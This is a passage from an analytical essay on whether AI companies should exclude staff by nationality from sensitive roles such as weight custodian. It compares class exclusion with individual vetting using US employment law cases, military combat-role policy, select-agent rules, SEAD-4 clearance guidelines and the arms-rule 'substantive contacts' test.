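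In that example, four of the ten dangerous applicants belonged to the class. If vetting catches 60% of them, exclusion stops 1.6 more on average and turns away about 186 more sound applicants, or roughly 116 for each additional dangerous applicant stopped. If vetting catches only 20% because checks on foreign records are weak, exclusion stops 3.2 more and turns away the same number of sound applicants, which halves the ratio to about 58.

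Whether 58 is too many depends on the role. A company that needs only four weight custodians might reasonably accept excluding the 58, because it can probably find four among the remaining candidates and nobody can undo a theft of the weights. The same rule would be much harder to accept if it kept 186 engineers from using the models they were hired to improve.

Exclusion is also faster than deep vetting, which may take months. A company that already knows its employees' nationalities can withdraw access within hours. This speed is useful when officials have just learned of a threat and know little about it. Anthropic's customers did not benefit from it in June because the company could not tell which of them the exclusion covered.

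Supporters can point to real thefts, such as that of a former Google engineer whom a court convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, as Mint reports. But individual cases do not show how common such theft is, and the figures that supporters cite tend to measure something else. US senators who want Chinese citizens barred from the National Laboratories have pointed to the roughly 3,200 who received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, according to LatestLY. That figure counts everyone in the group, but estimating *c* requires knowing how many of them did harm and how that rate compares with everybody else's.

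### What exclusion would cost

Khawam and Schnabel's first objection is that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts researchers from abroad. They cite Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

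None of these figures counts foreign persons in the legal sense. Someone born in Beijing may have since become a US citizen, and an American with an Oxford degree counts as foreign-educated. People who publish at conferences are a different group from the staff of AI companies, which do not release figures on nationality. The figures are good evidence that American AI depends on people from abroad, but they don't show how many employees an exclusion would remove from their work.

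The objection also depends on what those employees would do next. Khawam and Schnabel describe China as the main alternative destination and mention its recruitment programmes, such as Qiming. The State of AI summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff the company had argued to the government that staying ahead requires hiring the best people from anywhere. OpenAI has an interest in a large pool of candidates. An engineer barred from four custodian posts would probably stay and do other work, but one barred from every frontier model might well leave. The talent argument is therefore much stronger against a general bar than against closing a few posts.

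Their second objection is that nationality is a poor guide to risk. In the June order, Lutnick relied partly on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that step unprecedented. The order treated a Canadian engineer the same as a Russian one, but it did not cover permanent residents of the United States, such as the engineer later arrested at OpenAI.

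A rule limited to Chinese nationals would fit the fear better, but it would still use nationality as a proxy. If the danger is that a state will threaten an employee's family, the rule should depend on where the family lives. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may face the same pressure as Lin, and a Chinese citizen whose close relatives all live in Canada may face less. An assessor can ask about such ties directly, and arms rules already allow some companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of relying on nationality alone.

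Supporters of exclusion reply that an assessor may not find these ties. Relatives can be hard to trace from abroad, and a frightened employee may not mention them, whereas a passport is easy to check. Khawam and Schnabel rely partly on government help with vetting, since intelligence agencies may know things that a company cannot discover. The disagreement over exclusion is largely about how good that help would be. Nationality adds little if assessors can learn enough about a person's ties. Otherwise, it remains a crude but available warning sign, though discrimination law limits how far a private employer may act on it.

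Khawam and Schnabel instead propose graded access, much as the SL5 draft does. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would face a closer review of their foreign ties, and the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

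This works only if the company has barriers between the grades. At a company with a shared code repository like OpenAI's, light checks on ordinary staff would leave a good deal exposed. OpenAI seems to be working on the problem. In August the executive in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told The Indian Express. A company has a stronger case for temporary exclusions until it finishes such work.

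### The exclusion that Khawam and Schnabel accept

Khawam and Schnabel do accept one exclusion by nationality, for military technology. This technology falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the EAR. Officials generally refuse ITAR licence applications for Chinese nationals under a policy of denial, so a company cannot expect to obtain a licence.

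Suppose Lin now asks to become a capability tester. She would try to get a model without safeguards to explain how to build a chemical weapon, so that the company learns what the model can do. One answer might fall under the EAR, and she could perhaps get a licence for it. The next might be military technical data under ITAR. The company cannot know which rules apply until the model has answered, and by then Lin has read the answer. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies may have to exclude some employees from work designed to elicit weapons information, such as certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Lin could still use the company's models for other work, with the company keeping a record of her questions and the answers.

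This exclusion is far narrower than the June order and has a different justification. It rests on the government's refusal to grant licences, not on any finding that Chinese testers are more likely to misuse what they learn. If officials considered Chinese nationals' ITAR applications individually, the reason for a blanket exclusion would largely disappear.

Combined with graded access, the proposed nationality rule would also bar Lin from running the weapons test but, oddly, could in principle let her become weight custodian if she passed the most rigorous vetting. A custodian who can copy the weights could run the model privately and ask it the same questions. To make the two rules consistent, the company would have to ensure that no custodian can run or copy a model alone, or bar Lin from the custodian role too.

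## What employment law and other hazardous work show

If the government will not license Lin to see military technology, her employer has no decision to make. But if a company closes a post to a class of people on its own initiative, US employment law restricts what it can do, and the restrictions depend on the class.

### The battery workers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under an exception for a bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ), an employer may select by religion, sex or national origin, but not by race or colour, where this is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of its particular business. The leading case on the exception's scope is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991).

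Johnson Controls made batteries, and the lead in them can harm a fetus. In 1977 the company warned women of the risk and let them decide whether to work with lead. Between 1979 and 1983 eight employees became pregnant with blood lead levels above the one that federal safety regulators treated as critical for anyone planning a family. In 1982 the company barred every woman from lead work unless she had medical proof that she could not have children. One of the people who sued had chosen sterilisation to avoid losing her job. Another, a divorced woman of 50, lost pay when the company transferred her. A third, a man, had asked for leave to lower his lead level before becoming a father, and the company refused.

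All nine justices ruled against the company, though only five joined the main opinion. The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference, because it treated women and men differently despite evidence that lead also harms men's reproductive health. A BFOQ has to concern a worker's ability to do the job, and fertile women made batteries as efficiently as anyone else. The majority left decisions about future children to the parents.

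The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this with an earlier case, in which it had allowed a state to hire only men as guards for certain posts in maximum-security men's prisons. It did so because an attack on a guard for being a woman could endanger other people. Danger to the guard herself would not have been enough. In the same case, it refused to let employers use sex as a proxy for strength, even a fairly accurate one.

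Suppose the imagined company needs a red-teamer to draw descriptions of sexual violence out of a model, and a manager wants to offer the work only to men because he expects women to find it more upsetting. Like the lead policy, this would exclude women because of what the work would expose them to, and it would almost certainly fail in court. The company can tell every candidate what the material contains and let each one decide.

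Access exposure is a harder case. Justice White and two colleagues thought that protecting a fetus was as legitimate a concern as protecting inmates or airline passengers. The majority replied that keeping inmates and passengers safe is the central purpose of a prison or an airline, while battery making has no such connection with fetuses. A weight custodian's job is to keep the model from being stolen, so a company could probably show that security is central to it. But if the company refused everyone of Chinese origin, including American citizens, it would also need a factual basis for believing that "all or substantially all" of them could not do the job safely, and a few convictions for theft fall far short of that.

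The justices had described a second way to justify excluding a group in *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), a case about an airline that retired its flight engineers at 60. An employer may use age as a proxy if it proves that judging older workers individually is "impossible or highly impractical". The airline lost, but a main argument for closing posts by nationality is similar, that nobody can properly check some foreign records. A company that made this argument about national origin would have to prove it, and would struggle to do so if it already vetted people with foreign histories for other sensitive posts.

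### When one worker may be a danger

Disability law requires employers to assess risk person by person. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may exclude a person who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable adjustment to the job would remove or sufficiently reduce. Taylor, Silver and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Threat under the ADA*, trace the test to a 1987 case about a teacher who lost her job because she had tuberculosis. The Supreme Court accepted that some people with contagious diseases endanger others, but not that this justified treating all of them as dangerous. It sent the case back for an inquiry into the teacher's own condition.

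The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) regulation for such cases requires the employer to consider how long the risk will last, how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen (Code of Federal Regulations, *The ADA and its administrative regulations*, 1991). The employer must assess the person's present ability, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence. For a mental or emotional disability, EEOC guidance also requires the employer to identify the specific behaviour that would be dangerous, according to Taylor and colleagues.

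The statute mentions only threats to other people, but the regulation also covers threats to the worker. Chevron refused to hire Mario Echazabal, who had hepatitis C, at a refinery because its doctors thought the chemicals there would damage his liver. His own doctor disagreed. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, objected in its brief to the Supreme Court that employers would "shut the door on qualified individuals" whom they merely believed to be at risk (NCD (2002)). The justices unanimously upheld the regulation in *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), partly because employers also have a legal duty to keep workplaces safe. According to Oyez's case summary, they deferred to the agency's reading of the statute. The Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, though it left earlier decisions in place.

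To defend excluding Echazabal, Chevron still had to show that it had assessed him competently as an individual. Its doctors had no special training in liver disease, according to Quimbee's *Echazabal v. Chevron U.S.A*, and in 2003 an appeals court sent the case back because the quality of their assessment was in dispute. Johnson Controls had also wanted to keep people away from chemicals for the sake of someone's health, but it relied on sex alone and lost.

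The imagined company might have an agent reviewer with epilepsy and fear that a seizure during a shift would let an agent delete a customer's data. It cannot bar everyone with epilepsy, so it has to ask how often this person has seizures, whether medication controls them, and how much an agent could do before someone else intervened. It should also consider changing the job, for example by making the agent pause whenever its reviewer fails to respond. This may remove most of the risk, and it would also help if a reviewer fell asleep.

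*Echazabal* allows a company to refuse a red-teaming post to someone with post-traumatic stress disorder on the grounds that the work could harm them. The company must first get an assessment from someone who understands the condition and seriously consider alternatives, such as text without images or a different subject. The test is meant to exclude general assumptions, such as the belief that traumatised people should not read about torture.

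Courts differ on who has to prove the threat. Taylor and colleagues found that most put the burden on the employer, while some put it on the worker, especially when the job's essential duties involve other people's safety. Agent review probably fits that description, so whether a reviewer wins could depend on where the case arises, even with the same evidence.

The direct-threat test is a good model for a company's own vetting rules, because an assessor who has to specify the harm, give evidence about the particular person and consider changing the job will find it harder to reject someone on a vague suspicion. The test itself does not apply to loyalty, since debts and relatives abroad are not disabilities.

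### Clearances and citizenship

Employers have much more freedom when the government imposes the security requirement. Title VII lets them reject a person who has not met a national security requirement set for the post by statute or presidential order, as *The national security exception* in the Code of Federal Regulations confirms. In a decision on a federal worker's appeal, the EEOC (2026) repeated that it cannot review the denial of a clearance or the requirement to have one. An engineer who believes that officials denied her a clearance because of her parents' birthplace therefore has little chance of getting the EEOC to examine the reasons. The EEOC can still examine whether an agency suspended a clearance in a discriminatory way, as it noted in another appeal.

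Mondaq's *EEOC issues guidance on criminal background checks* explains that the exception applies after the government has denied or revoked a clearance. It apparently does not apply when an employer rejects someone it thinks would be refused one.

This matters to AI companies because most of their sensitive posts involve commercial secrets, for which the government issues no clearance. If the imagined company needs a weight custodian for a classified defence project and officials refuse Daniel a clearance, it can safely turn him down. If it rejects him for an ordinary custodian post under its own SenL-5 checks, the exception does not apply, even if the company calls those checks a clearance, and he can challenge the decision as discriminatory.

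A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, forbids employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss a "protected individual". The term covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, presidential order or government contract requires the discrimination. Employers may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

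Inês, who has a work visa, is not a protected individual. The company may therefore reject her for lacking permanent status, but Title VII still forbids it to reject her for being Portuguese. An employer who wanted to exclude people of one origin could use immigration status as a pretext. Advertising a custodian job for "US citizens only" is riskier for the company, because it excludes recent permanent residents, who are protected. Export rules cannot justify the restriction, because they do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, but a defence contract that required citizens could justify it.

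The text of the ban covers hiring and dismissal but does not mention which models or files an existing employee may use. A company that quietly withdraws a permanent resident's access may therefore face less legal risk than one that refuses to hire the same person. Title VII does cover the terms of employment, but it prohibits discrimination based on national origin, not citizenship as such.

Officials do enforce the citizenship rules. According to the Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits*, the appliance maker Whirlpool agreed in June 2026 to pay $125,000 in penalties and set up a $100,000 compensation fund after one of its sites demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens and dismissed people who did not supply them. Sums of that size would hardly deter an AI company that feared losing a model, but an order to hire the person it rejected, which the statute also allows, might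 deter it.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats discrimination by nationality as race discrimination, so Inês would have a claim if a London company closed the post to her because she was Portuguese. The company could defend the exclusion as an occupational requirement or as a safeguard for national security. Either way, it would have to show that the exclusion was proportionate, and a tribunal could ask whether vetting her would have been enough. The security defence does not depend on a government clearance programme. British law thus gives the rejected engineer more protection than US citizenship law does, but it also gives the company a defence that Title VII lacks.

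### Women in ground combat

The US armed forces replaced a ban on a whole class of people with standards applied to each individual. Title VII does not apply to uniformed personnel, so for decades defence secretaries set the rules themselves.

The Pentagon's 1988 "risk rule" closed non-combat units to women if the danger of direct combat, hostile fire or capture was as great there as in the combat units they supported. The rule was based only on exposure to danger, regardless of a woman's ability to do the job. In 1994 the Pentagon replaced it with a narrower rule that let women hold any post they qualified for, except in units below brigade level whose main mission was direct combat on the ground.

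That line made little sense in Iraq and Afghanistan. The War Horse's *Hegseth's study of women in combat is designed to reach one conclusion* (2026) describes how women there guarded convoys, went on missions with special operations soldiers and often came under fire. The rule still barred them from the posts that led to training, medals and promotion, even though it no longer kept them out of danger. Four servicewomen and an advocacy group sued. In January 2013 the defence secretary withdrew the 1994 rule and gave the services until 2016 to open every post or justify an exemption.

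The Marine Corps wanted an exemption and ran an experiment to support its case. It formed a task force of roughly 400 Marine volunteers, about 100 of them women. In 2015, all-male and mixed squads and crews carried out the same tasks, such as marching under load, firing at targets and moving casualties. The Corps' published summary reported that all-male groups did better on 93 of 134 tasks and mixed groups on two. It also reported muscle and bone injury rates of 40.5% for women and 18.8% for men.

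Critics, including the Navy secretary, objected that the Corps had tried to show that men are stronger than women instead of setting minimum standards and seeing who could meet them, according to Military Times' *Groups seek clarity on motive behind Pentagon’s study of women in combat* (2026). Some added that many of the men had already served in combat units, while most of the women had just finished infantry training. The Navy secretary refused to support the exemption, and in December 2015 the Pentagon opened all combat jobs to women.

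The objection about standards is the stronger of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to join gun crews, and 80 of the men but only 30 of the women can load shells at the required rate. An experiment would find that men are much better on average. A rule admitting only men on the basis of that finding would turn away 30 capable women and, without a loading test, accept 20 men who cannot do the job.

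The Corps was right that a squad might perform worse than its members' separate results suggest. An injury that develops over months also will not show up in an afternoon's test. These are reasons for a longer test, perhaps with whole squads. They would support excluding women as a class only if no test could identify the women who would cope.

Since then, thousands of women have served in Army ground combat units and hundreds in similar Marine units. In February 2026 a senator asked the senior enlisted leaders of each service whether standards had fallen to accommodate women, and The War Horse reports that all of them said no. They were judging their own organisations, so their answers are not independent evidence, but nobody seems to have produced better evidence that standards had fallen.

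Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has changed the fitness standards for combat jobs, although women in those jobs already had to pass the same job-specific tests as men. The services' general fitness tests had adjusted scores for sex and age. Military Times' *Pentagon codifies fitness standards across branches* (2026) reports that rules published on 31 August 2026 hold people in more than 80 combat occupations to male-based scores on the general tests, with a required average of 70%. The Marine Corps began scoring this way in January. The War Horse's *Hegseth made the fitness test harder for women in combat roles* (2026) found from Corps data that more than 90% of the 400 women in the Corps' combat specialties who took the spring test passed. This is encouraging, but the women were a small group who had already completed combat training, so the result is weak evidence of how future applicants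 would do.

The new scores still fall with age, although a soldier of 40 has to carry the same load in combat as a soldier of 20. The scores therefore seem to measure fitness relative to other men of the same age rather than what combat demands, which is a weaker basis for deciding who may fight. An AI company could make a similar mistake by requiring ten years of continuous US residence for every sensitive post. The rule would apply to everyone, but it would exclude most foreign engineers without testing what they would do with their access. If a rejected applicant sued under Title VII, the company might have to show that the requirement was related to the job and necessary for the business.

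The class exclusion may return. In December 2025 the Pentagon's personnel chief announced a new study of mixed ground combat units. In April 2026 the department moved the study from a research institute to a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where a leader of the 2015 experiment is in charge of it. Hegseth relied heavily on that experiment in a book that argued against women in combat units. In October three civil rights groups sued for the records behind the new study. The study will have the same weakness as its predecessor if it reports only averages and not how many individuals can meet the standard.

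### Strength and loyalty

The lesson from combat roles applies well to judging competence. An officer who had served with the Army's Rangers said it becomes clear "very quickly" who is contributing when a team has to move 40 ammunition cans (The War Horse). The instructor sees the ability itself, the soldier cannot fake it, and the Army can repeat the test a month later. A company can run a similar test on people who review AI agents' actions by planting harmful steps in a simulated session and recording which reviewers stop them.

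A company cannot test weight custodians for loyalty the way an employer tests recruits for fitness. An assessor sees debts, contacts and answers to questions, all of which a determined spy can arrange. A custodian who will never steal the model may look the same as one who is waiting for an offer. The company also gets much less feedback. Instructors notice within weeks if a fitness standard is too low, but a company may find out that its vetting is too weak only after a theft, if at all.

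Weak vetting strengthens the case for excluding whole classes of applicants, as the first section's comparison showed, but it also weakens the evidence for excluding any particular class. The Marine Corps could measure its squads' performance by timing them, but a company that cannot recognise disloyal applicants cannot count how many belong to each class, so it cannot tell which class, if any, to exclude.

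### The list and the assessment for dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face the same difficulty, since a scientist who can grow the anthrax bacterium safely may also be able to misuse it. For the pathogens and toxins it covers, known as select agents, US law first excludes certain classes of people and then assesses individuals.

After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent. Restricted persons include people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people who have been committed to a mental institution. They also include nationals of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. A 2002 law added an FBI check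 on everyone who is to have access to select agents.

Most of these categories concern a person's record rather than their origin. The nationality category is much narrower than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. China is not on the terrorism list, so the statute alone would not stop Lin from working with Ebola virus.

The anthrax case exposed a weakness in the list. A check for criminal convictions was unlikely to find someone like Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded was the sender. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for years at an army laboratory. He died in 2008, before any trial, so no court tested the FBI's conclusion. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the army had known about it.

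Since 2012, laboratories have therefore also had to assess whether people are suitable before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, which include the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. They must keep assessing those people afterwards. The regulations leave much of the method to the laboratory, so an assessor can consider things no list could cover, but two laboratories may reach different decisions about the same scientist. The nuclear industry has a comparable reliability programme for its staff.

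An AI company could adopt the same sequence, with a quick records check for everyone who can reach a sensitive model and a full assessment only for SenL-4 and SenL-5. In both kinds of work, taking inventory is poor protection against theft. A thief can grow a large supply of bacteria from a tiny sample that a count of vials could miss, and a company whose weights have been copied still has all its own files.

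A laboratory can rely on the government, through the FBI check, to apply the statutory list, but an AI company that wrote a similar list would have to apply it alone and defend it under employment law. Barring certain nationalities could lead to claims under Title VII, and automatically barring anyone who has been committed to a mental institution would conflict with disability law, which requires individual assessment. Congress could remove much of this legal risk by writing a list for access to model weights and having a federal agency apply it, but it would have to decide which nationalities, if any, to include.

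## Vetting the individual

There is no federal list of people who may not handle model weights, so AI companies have to judge candidates themselves. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to run background checks on employees and contractors with certain kinds of access, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is one of the code's four requirements on insider threats. In the United States, Anthropic has promised several clearance levels, but the promise does not specify what the company will check about applicants.

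How thorough a background check needs to be depends on the attacker. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a non-state attacker from outside a company as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The SL5 draft assumes 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. A criminal records search may be a reasonable precaution against a small gang trying to place someone inside, because the gang has few people to choose from, but a state can find a recruit with no record.

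### Inês and Daniel apply

The SL5 draft outlines a fuller procedure. The imagined company might apply it as follows when Inês, the Portuguese engineer, and Daniel, the US citizen with a hidden contract, both want to be weight custodian.

The company first establishes who each candidate is. Gekker and colleagues describe how North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's computers running so that the operatives can control them from abroad. Every later check on such an applicant would examine the record of the person whose name they stole. The company therefore inspects each passport in person, compares the candidate's face with a recording of the video interview, and asks a former teacher or manager to confirm that this is the person they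 knew. It also has to confirm who Inês was before she arrived, even though she has worked in the office for six years.

Both candidates then complete what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86". The original, Standard Form 86, is the US security clearance questionnaire, on which applicants list their homes, jobs, relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The company can check the private version only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. Inês writes that her brother lives in Macau and works for a telecoms company partly owned by the Chinese state, and that she visits him every year. Daniel leaves out his contract with the competitor. If the company ever discovers the contract, it will also have his false written statement as evidence against him.

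Under the draft, staff at all five Sensitivity Levels, including the office coordinator, fill in this form. Khawam and Schnabel's lighter checks for most employees seem wiser, because a foreign intelligence service could use a company's records of everyone's debts and family ties to find people to blackmail. In 2015 US officials disclosed that hackers had stolen the government's background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people.

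Next, an investigator checks the records. Standard commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. For Inês, the investigator also has to contact courts and employers in Lisbon. Daniel's former employers confirm the dates he gave, but nobody calls the competitor, because he did not list it.

For SenL-4 and SenL-5 posts, Thiergart and colleagues add interviews with the candidate and with references to assess character and reliability. Candidates tend to name people who like them, so a careful interviewer asks each reference who else worked with the candidate and calls that person too. Daniel would probably have passed without such a call, in which a former colleague mentions that he spent much of last year working for the competitor.

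### Weighing what turns up

The company now has to decide what a brother in Macau and a hidden contract mean. For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the criteria that US officials use for clearances. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually called SEAD-4, took effect in June 2017. They group possible concerns under 13 headings:

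- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

The official who decides, called an adjudicator, weighs favourable and unfavourable information together to judge the whole person, without giving any heading a fixed number of points. One serious problem can still be enough for a refusal.

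The adjudicator judges conduct by nine factors: how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, why they did it, whether it exposes them to pressure, and how likely it is to happen again. Daniel does badly on most of them. He took the contract last year, as an adult and for money, and the competitor could now threaten to reveal it. A candidate who had hidden a summer job at 19 and admitted it two decades later would do much better. Lying on the form is also a serious concern in itself under SEAD-4, because the process depends on information from candidates.

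Inês's brother does not disqualify her. Under SEAD-4, contact with a relative abroad is a concern if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, and the adjudicator considers which country the relative lives in and what position they hold. If her brother handles customers' bills and does not depend on her for money, the risk is probably low. It would be higher if he worked with Chinese security officials, even if Inês had done nothing wrong.

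If the adjudicator still has doubts, SEAD-4 requires a decision in favour of national security, which means against the candidate. But an adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or with measures that make a specific risk manageable. The company could, for example, appoint Inês on condition that she reports any approach to her or her brother and never releases a copy of the weights on her own.

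One requirement in the guidelines, unquestionable loyalty to the United States, does not suit Inês. She is a Portuguese citizen who owes the United States no such loyalty, and nearly all her relatives count as foreign contacts. The guidelines also acknowledge that no positive test for allegiance exists. An AI company should probably replace the question of allegiance with the narrower question of whether any person, company or government could induce her to give the model away. It can ask the same question about Daniel.

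SEAD-4 also excludes a few classes of people. A law called the Bond Amendment bars current users of illegal drugs from holding a clearance, and agencies cannot make exceptions. The law also bars some other groups, such as people who have spent at least a year in prison for a crime, from the most sensitive information. Agencies can grant them waivers in deserving cases but must record the reasons for each one. An AI company that excludes a class could likewise allow waivers and record its reasons, which would show whether the exclusion often catches people whom the company ends up trusting.

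### Contacts instead of nationality

US arms rules contain a more specific test of foreign ties. It applies when a foreign company or government with permission to receive American defence technology employs someone with another nationality, such as a British manufacturer's engineer who is also an Indian citizen. Khawam and Schnabel consider it a useful model for vetting an American AI company's own staff, although it does not cover them.

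The State Department (2011) introduced the test and required these employers to screen such employees, make a positive decision to allow access, and keep records. Under the current text, eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, an employer can rely on a clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and look for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The contacts include:

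- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people there, or pay from there
- continued allegiance to the country, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion

Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee who has substantive contacts with certain countries, including China, is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

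The test distinguishes between some people whom a nationality rule would treat alike. A Chinese citizen who left as a child and no longer has links with the country could pass, whereas a Canadian who receives a consulting fee from Shanghai might not. But Lin, the Chinese engineer, calls her parents in Chengdu every week, so the presumption would apply to her. For someone with an ordinary family life, the test can produce much the same result as a nationality rule.

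Taken literally, the test would also cover far too many people at an AI company. Almost every researcher has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, because some of their colleagues are Chinese. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the rules, describes "substantive contact" as a discretionary standard, and employers can ask it for advice as a last resort. An AI company would have to specify which contacts matter, for example regular payments, unexplained travel, or close relatives whom a government could threaten. It should also ask American candidates about them, since US citizens can also be in debt to foreign companies.

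The arms rules also still use nationality. A separate exemption lets foreign employers give unclassified defence technology to staff who are nationals only of countries in NATO or the European Union, or of Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, without screening them for substantive contacts. Employers are supposed to use the contacts test if their own country's laws prevent them from using this exemption, presumably because those laws forbid sorting staff by nationality. Because the test is partly a fallback, it is weaker evidence that officials think contacts predict diversion better than nationality does.

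### What a private employer cannot find out

A government investigator can look into a candidate's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment, and a candidate who gives false answers can face legal consequences as well as lose the job. The investigator may also be able to check the candidate's name with intelligence agencies. A private company has none of these powers and often has only the candidate's word. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help to meet the threat they describe.

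State laws impose further limits, and California's matter most because most of the leading US AI companies are headquartered there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer obtains a report on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life from an outside agency. Federal law has a similar category, but it covers only information from interviews with people who know the candidate. California's covers information from any source, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).

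If the imagined company hires an agency to investigate Daniel, it must notify him in writing and get his written permission. The notice must name the agency and describe the nature and scope of the investigation, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. It must also state that he can inspect the agency's file on him and get a copy.

The penalties are unlikely to worry a large company. Under the California Civil Code's *Remedies* (2010), an employer that broke the rules owed the person their actual damages or $10,000, whichever was greater, plus legal costs. A company that broke the rules once with each of 20 candidates would owe at least $200,000.

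Disclosure to the candidate is a bigger problem. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. If Daniel were working for a foreign service, his handlers would learn from the file what investigators had noticed and missed.

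The California Civil Code's *Obligations Of Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2009) let people inspect the information in their files, but allowed an agency to withhold sources it had consulted only for the report. Daniel could therefore read that somebody had mentioned his contract without learning who, though he might guess. That helps a nervous former colleague, but it does not answer Lyons's objection, which is about the assessment itself.

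### Help from the government

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could fill part of this gap. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting.

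Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. They could meet that deadline without vetting anyone, because the memorandum lists vetting only as a possibility. It also gives them no new legal powers. It does not require them to announce the partnerships, so a company could be receiving help without the public knowing.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence from a company and only recommend whether it should give a person access. That would reduce the conflict with ICRAA, since the company would not hold the assessment. They also suggest that Congress could override the disclosure rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. Gekker and colleagues describe an option in which officials carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

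Any of these would probably reveal things that the imagined company could not find. If officials knew that Inês's brother regularly met a Chinese intelligence officer, they could warn the company about meetings that a commercial investigator probably would not discover. But an unexplained recommendation would be hard to use. The company could not tell whether officials had found a payment from a foreign service or merely disliked the brother's employer, and Inês could not correct a mistake. The company might also lack a defence if she sued for discrimination, because a recommendation is not obviously a security requirement imposed by statute or presidential order.

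A company may also hesitate to give the government a list of the staff in its most sensitive roles. In the same memorandum, Trump tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, so a company in a dispute with the administration might fear that officials would use the vetting as leverage. In what seems to be a later edition of its standard, the SL5 Task Force describes a government partnership as the strongest option and its own Sensitivity Levels as an alternative that companies can use without government help.

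The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but did not include them in their ten most important. This seems reasonable, because background checks are fairly cheap to improve but their benefits are hard to demonstrate.

### Ten bad actors among 10,000 staff

Nobody knows how well vetting predicts who will misuse their access. A company never learns what a rejected candidate would have done, and it may count an employee who steals undetected as a vetting success. Known cases show that checks can fail, but not how often. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, vetting failed to keep him away from anthrax, but there is no count of the people similar checks have stopped.

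A company could measure part of its vetting process by asking a security firm to send in applicants with invented identities or hidden jobs, then counting how many its own investigators catch. This would be a good test of how well the investigators detect lies, but it would reveal little about how an honest employee would respond if someone threatened them three years later.

Even accurate vetting flags mostly honest people when bad actors are rare. Suppose a company vets 10,000 staff, ten of whom would misuse their access. Suppose also that, as in the first section's example, vetting catches 60% of bad actors and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would find six bad actors and flag about 500 honest people, or about 83 for each bad actor found. In the earlier example, where one applicant in 100 was dangerous, the same vetting flagged about eight honest people for each dangerous one it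 found.

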